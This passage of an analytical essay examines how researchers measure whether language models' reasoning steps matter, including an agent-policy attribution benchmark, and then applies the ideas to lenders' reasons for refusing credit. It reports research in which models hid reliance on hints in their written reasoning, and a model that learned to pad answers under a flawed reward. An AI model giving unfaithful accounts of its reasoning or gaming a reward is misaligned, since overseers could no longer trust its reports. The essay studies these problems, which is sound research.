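They call reasoning "decorative" if at most 20% of its steps are necessary and writing it adds no more than 20 percentage points to the model's accuracy. If few steps are necessary but accuracy rises by more than that, they call it "scaffolding". Their example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of the maths problems with reasoning and 2% without it. If accuracy rises and more than 20% of the steps are necessary, they call the reasoning "genuine".

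Some of the figures for genuine reasoning are hard to believe. When o4-mini saw a whole film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. The verdict was either "positive" or "negative", so guessing would have matched it about half the time. Many replies likely contained no readable verdict, and the scoring counted them as changes. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which scored 3% on the reviews without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried other prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but the model's score fell to 0%, which makes a formatting problem more likely.

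Misreading a model's answers can greatly inflate its measured necessity. On news topics, a faulty answer-reading program gave Claude a necessity of 73%, while the corrected program gave 3.5%. Unstable answers can also produce high necessity. Another model, Nemotron-Ultra, had a necessity of 73% on medical questions but answered only 26% of them correctly.

### Would redundancy require a thousand routes?

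The low figures raise a different problem, which Basu and Chakraborty anticipate. A model that reached its answer by several routes would also keep that answer when it lost one step. They reply with a bound on the number of routes. Suppose a trace contains *k* independent routes, each enough for the answer. Deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so they argue that

necessity ≤ 1/*k*

GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, or 1/1,000. The researchers conclude that if redundancy explained this result, the model would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a single review. They reject that explanation as absurd.

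But this reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/necessity. A necessity of 1/1,000 is therefore consistent with any number of routes up to 1,000, including two.

The loan example shows that two routes are enough for the necessity to be zero. Suppose the four steps of the trace report that the applicant has a low income, high debt, a missed payment and a short credit history. The model knows the lender's rule but has no other information about her. Deleting any one step leaves one pair complete, so the refusal stands. The necessity is therefore zero, although the bound for two routes allows up to one half and the refusal depends entirely on what the steps report.

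The bound also misleads when necessity is high. A step whose deletion changes the answer must belong to every route, just as a necessary feature must belong to every sufficient set. If three routes had no step in common, no step would be necessary. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless infer from MiniMax-M2.5's necessity of 37% that it used about three routes. The model wrote about eight steps per review, and a single route with three of them would give a necessity of 3/8, or 37.5%.

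GPT-5.4 wrote about seven steps per review, so its 0.1% amounts to one necessary step in roughly 145 reviews. Its traces might usually make the same point twice, the model might be able to judge the review without any steps, or it might ignore what it writes. Deleting one step at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Deleting steps in combination can show whether they are decorative. In the loan trace, deleting the low income and the missed payment together leads to approval. If the steps were decorative, the refusal would remain even with all four deleted. Basu and Chakraborty come close to this test when they ask models to answer without reasoning. On film reviews, reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 1 percentage point and Claude's by 5, and raised GPT-OSS-120B's by 6. These results support the "decorative" label much better than the bound does, although they compare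 average accuracy, not individual answers.

Even then, the written steps may have contributed to the answer. A model that can judge a review directly may still have judged it from its steps, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

Another of their experiments, using short artificial reviews they wrote, suggests that repeated evidence matters. Claude's necessity was 3% when a review had one telling word to repeat and 35% when it had conflicting signals.

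### Altering steps instead of deleting them

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to give credit to steps that matter without being necessary. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and make the model answer immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

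Each effect is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. The first effect shows whether the step was needed, and the second shows whether it could support the answer without reliable help. If a trace consists of two steps that are each enough for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, so a deletion test gives neither step any credit. This score gives 1 to the earlier step and ½ to the later one.

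It does less well when a route has several steps. Suppose the loan trace lists low income, high debt, the missed payment and the short history in that order, and altering a step makes that feature harmless:

| Step | Effect with earlier steps intact | Effect with earlier steps altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Missed payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

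Only high debt gets credit, because it completes the first pair. The missed payment and the short history come after the refusal is settled, and neither is enough by itself when the earlier steps are altered. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss some causal routes.

They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, it kept most of its accuracy. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than deleting steps one at a time, because the steps were all missing at once.

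They could also influence whether a model used a step. In some traces, they planted errors before a correct check, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. Adding a particular pattern to the model's internal values while it processed the check recovered the correct answer in up to 51% of these cases. The check could therefore change the answer, even though the model had not originally used it.

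### When a second route counts as waste

Some researchers study redundant steps mainly to shorten traces. The labelling instructions in *ATTNPO* (2026) class steps as redundant if they use another method to derive a correct answer the model has already reached. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tells models to leave out any step whose removal would not affect correctness. Leaving out such steps saves time and computing power. But someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did may need both routes, and the shorter trace may omit the one the model relied on.

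In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the written support for each reasoning step with what the model uses to predict it. They identify a minimal set of earlier steps from which the step follows, then measure how much the rest of the trace affects the model's prediction. They treat this extra dependence as unfaithful. In maths and in questions that combine several facts, models whose answers showed more of this dependence were also less certain. The dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answers were right, so a correct answer is little evidence that the written reasoning is faithful.

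Their method records only one supporting set per step. If it recorded only the first calculation in the sum-of-squares problem, the numbers 3 and 7 and the check would fall outside the path to the answer. The method would then count the check's dependence on those numbers as inefficient reasoning, even though the numbers and the check form a complete route to the answer on their own.

### What happened when the model wrote the step

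A model may have needed a step to produce its reasoning trace even if it can reread the trace without that step and reach the same answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the model still needs a step and whether it wrote the step in vain. Suppose one step led the model to write the next, which states the answer. Deleting the earlier step doesn't change the model's answer, because the later step still states it. But the model might never have written the later step without the earlier one.

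To test this, we would have to delete the earlier step and everything after it, then let the model continue many times. Basu and Chakraborty describe an earlier method, *Thought Anchors* (2025), that uses 100 sampled continuations to find the sentences that matter. This takes much more compute than rereading a fixed trace, but it also measures how a step influences later steps.

Neither approach can find a reason the model left out. In research that Basu and Chakraborty cite, models that relied on a hint acknowledged it in only 1% to 20% of cases. If a hint settled the answer, the written steps would look unnecessary, but deleting them would not reveal the hint.

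Chowdhury and Manocha describe their aim as behavioural, not mechanistic, so a core doesn't establish how the model first reached its answer. Even as a test of behaviour, their method has no independent list of correct cores to check its results against.

### A hidden rule with known answers

In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for which such a list exists. An AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) asks to perform an action, and a fixed policy allows or blocks it. Another language model is given the request and the decision, but not the policy, and must say which features of the request were enough for the decision.

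The policy has nine rules and ten features, such as the tool, the destination and whether the message contains passwords or other credentials. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to find every minimal sufficient set for each decision. In one example, the policy blocks an email that would send credentials to a public website. The only minimal sufficient set contains the tool, the destination and the credentials. The sender also has two previous violations and a destructive purpose, which look incriminating but are not in the set.

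The model has 30 turns. In each one, it can:

- change the request and see what the policy decides
- ask whether a set of features is sufficient
- give its final answer

An answer is exact if it matches one of the minimal sufficient sets. The researchers also record whether the answer is sufficient, what share of its features belong to at least one minimal set (precision), and how many more features it has than the smallest minimal set (surplus). A positive surplus generally indicates padding. More than one minimal set exists for 52% of requests, so an exact answer may omit other sufficient grounds for the decision.

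With no training for the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact answer in 58% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time, but they included an average of two unneeded features. A one-sentence instruction to remove unneeded features raised the two models' exact scores to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 50%, mainly because 46% of its attempts ended after replies in the wrong format.

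The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of the procedure that starts with every feature and drops those it can. On 64 requests, the results included:

| Method | Exact | Sufficient | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dropping procedure itself | 100% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Small model, 2,000 examples of the procedure | 92% | 98% | 0.38 |
| Haiku 4.5 with the extra instruction | 81% | 91% | 0.25 |
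| Small model, 148 examples from larger models | 53% | 78% | 1.17 |
| Changing one feature at a time | 52% | 52% | −1.08 |
| Random changes | 0% | 80% | 3.56 |

Changing one feature at a time is the but-for test, and its results show how overdetermination limits it. The method tries every alternative value of each feature and cites the features that can change the decision by themselves. These are the features that belong to every minimal sufficient set. Together they are sufficient only if there is just one such set, which explains why the method was exact and sufficient in the same 52% of cases. Everything it cites belongs to a minimal set, so its precision of 75% implies that it cited nothing for about a quarter of the requests, as would happen with the overdetermined loan refusal.

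The small model's skill didn't carry over well to three public policies it had not seen in training. Its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time, but only 48% were exact. Haiku with the extra instruction was exact on all 47 requests it tried from the same policies. The small model had learned a routine for using its turns on the original ten features, and on the new policies it no longer reliably removed what was superfluous.

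The researchers then took another copy of the small model that had learned from larger models and trained it further with rewards based on the known answers. The first reward gave more weight to being sufficient and including relevant features than to being exact. The model learned to add unneeded features, which rose from an average of 0.5 to 2 per answer, and its exact answers fell from 58% to 33%. A corrected reward removed the incentive to pad, but the model was then exact on 56% of the 64 requests, barely more than the 53% before this training. A second attempt with the same corrected reward made another copy much worse.

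The experiment measures how well a model can find the reasons for another system's decisions, not whether it reports its own reasons truthfully. A model could get every request right and still give a false account of the reasons for its answer to a medical question. In the experiment, the model also has a tool that always reports correctly whether a set is sufficient, and no such tool exists for a large language model's own answers.

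## Reasons given for refused credit

In the experiment with the hidden policy, an answer counted as exact if it matched any minimal sufficient set. People who must act on an explanation may need more than one set, or a different kind of evidence. Lenders in the United States face this problem whenever they refuse an application, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give the applicant the reasons for the refusal.

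### What a lender must disclose

*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It must identify the "principal reason(s)" and can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

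An official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds some detail:

- The regulation sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

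The sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist with close equivalents of all four features in the loan example: insufficient income, excessive obligations in relation to income, delinquent credit obligations and limited credit experience. A lender can't tick the nearest item if it used a different factor.

The CFPB also issued two circulars about these notices, one on complex algorithms and one on the sample forms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. But *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the agency withdrew 67 documents that day without questioning the content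 of any of them. The regulation and commentary remain in force.

In 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The change took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit and still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

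Bank supervisors have not filled the gap left by the circulars. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. It covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the watchdog group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

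### How one bank's researchers would choose the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use the procedure as a case study. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
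3. Use a kind of Shapley value called B-Shap to calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap between the reference's score and the applicant's.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, which rises with the predicted risk.

This amounts to choosing the notice whose factors have the highest average contribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, one test of faithfulness ranks notices in the same order as average contribution does. The test replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then records how far the score falls and what share of the notice's factors were in the group. It repeats this for different groups, giving more weight to very small and very large ones, and calculates the correlation between the fall and the share. A notice does well if the score tends to fall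 further when more of its factors are replaced.

We can apply this test to the applicant with a low income (A), high debt (B), a missed payment (C) and a short credit history (D). If we score refusal as 1 and approval as 0, and the reference has none of the four problems, every notice with two reasons gets the same correlation, about 0.54. The test therefore can't distinguish A and B, which are enough for refusal, from A and C, which are not.

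### What the law supports and what it leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the boundary between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short of qualifying. The commentary points the same way. One of its two example methods looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. (The other compares her with all applicants, and lenders may use any method that gives similar results.)

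The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Compared with that profile, an applicant's income might look low enough to be listed as a principal reason for refusal, even though she earns slightly more than people the lender only just approved.

The law does not specify how to treat factors that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5, independently of other factors. B-Shap splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either the short history or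 the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the heavy credit use was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The notice could also fail as advice. This applicant is 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 3.5 above it. If she corrects both factors in her notice, she will still be 4 above the reference and will be refused again. If she corrects her credit use and the delinquency instead, she will be only 2.5 above it, which is below the lender's limit.

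One argument for splitting the joint effect is that counting all 4 points towards both factors, as attributable fractions do, counts them twice. But this justifies the ranking only if a "principal reason" is a factor with a large share of the responsibility for the score. The regulation doesn't require that reading, and lenders don't have to disclose shares.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a reliable alternative, because it misses overdetermination. Suppose either a short history or heavy credit use is enough to trigger the 4-point penalty. If an applicant has both, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to contribute. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice open. They also leave other parts of the test, including its use of a correlation, for future work.

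B-Shap gives each factor a value of 2 whether the penalty requires both factors or either one is enough. To avoid the penalty, the applicant has to correct only one factor in the first case but both in the second.

### Three notices for the same refusal

The lender in the loan example could send the applicant any of three notices.

The first explanation cites low income and high debt (A and B). It is true, and these two factors are enough for refusal, but she still won't get the loan if she corrects both. The second explanation cites low income and the missed payment (A and C). These two are not enough for refusal on their own, but she will get the loan if she corrects them.

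The third lists both pairs. It is longer, but four reasons are within the number the commentary describes as helpful. To be useful, it has to show how the features combine, as in "We refuse applicants who have both a low income and high debt, or both a recent missed payment and a short credit history." A plain list of the four features would be allowed, because lenders need not explain how a factor counted, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether to correct one feature, two or all four.

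Which notice is best depends on what she wants to do with it:

| Purpose | What she needs | A and B | A and C | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for discrimination or errors | Every feature that belongs to a pie | Two of four | Two of four | All four |
| Contest the decision | Every complete ground for refusal | One of two | None | Both |
| Improve her chances | A set of changes that leads to approval | None | One of four | All four |

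Congress required these notices partly because it expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. Suppose the lender's second pair were a short credit history and being unmarried. Lenders may not hold marital status against an applicant. A notice that cited only low income and high debt would be true, but it would hide the illegal ground. Changing only the applicant's marital status in the model wouldn't reveal it either, because the first pair would still produce a refusal.

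To find errors, the applicant also needs to know every feature that counted. If the missed payment is a mistake, correcting it won't reverse the refusal, but it will leave her with only one pair to deal with. She also needs the recorded values, since she can't tell from "length of residence" what length the lender had on file. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes with the agency that compiled it. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it. This will help people find errors, but it won't show them which data mattered.

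Contesting a decision is different because the lender needs only one complete ground to defend a refusal, while the applicant has to defeat all of them. If she shows that her debt was acceptable, the lender can still rely on the missed payment and the short history. A notice that cites A and C makes the refusal look easier to contest than it is. She could correctly object that the lender approves other people with those two problems, but the lender could then cite either sufficient pair.

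The second notice is enough to help her improve her chances if she can raise her income. If she can't, but could pay off some debt, the full list shows her another way to get the loan.

The commentary partly supports the fuller notice. All four features played equivalent parts in the refusal, so if any was a principal reason, the others seem to be too. Leaving out two would then break the rule against omitting principal reasons.

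That argument assumes a program that checks both pairs. The program that stops early refuses this applicant for the missed payment and the short history without checking her income or debt, so a notice citing A and B would not describe factors the lender "actually considered". The commentary has a similar rule for lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgment. If the score leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If an application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from the person's review, even if the score used the same factors. In these cases, lenders have to give reasons from the process that produced the refusal, not just reasons that would have been enough for one.

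### Where pies are a poor fit

Many lenders don't use rules like the one in the loan example. One of the sample notices is for a system that gives applicants points for each item of information and refuses those who have too few. Suppose an applicant is 20 points below the pass mark. Compared with a reference applicant who is 10 points above it, she is 14 points lower on payment record, 9 lower on length of credit history, 5 lower on debt and 2 lower on income.

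There are three minimal sufficient sets for her refusal: the payment record alone, the short history with the debt, and the short history with the income. She would learn less from a list of these sets than from the four numbers. If she brings the two worst factors up to the reference's level, she gains 23 points and passes, and no other two factors would be enough. The score is a sum of separate points, so B-Shap has no joint effects to divide, and its contributions are the same four numbers. If the reference has the average points of people who only just passed, the Wells Fargo procedure and the commentary's first method give the same reasons. The objection about interactions applies only to models that have them, though interactions are one reason a lender might prefer machine learning to a table of points.

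Even when a model combines features as pies do, an applicant may not be able to change them separately. Galhotra and colleagues warn that the smallest change to a model's inputs may not correspond to anything a person can do, because features affect each other. If the lender measures debt relative to income, a pay rise improves both A and B. Waiting a few years improves both C and D, since the missed payment is no longer recent and the credit history is longer. The applicant could therefore break both pairs with two actions, earning more and waiting, which together change all four features. However, opening a credit card to build up a history might add to her debt.

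Finally, the full list of pies soon becomes too long for a short notice. With three separate pairs, four reasons can cover two complete grounds for refusal or at least one feature from each pair, but not all six features. With five separate pairs, four reasons can't include one feature from each. The commentary's figure of four is only advice, so a lender could list more, but fewer applicants would read to the end. If the lender keeps the notice short, it has to choose among true reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite research warning that companies can use this kind of freedom to pick the explanations that are hardest to contest.
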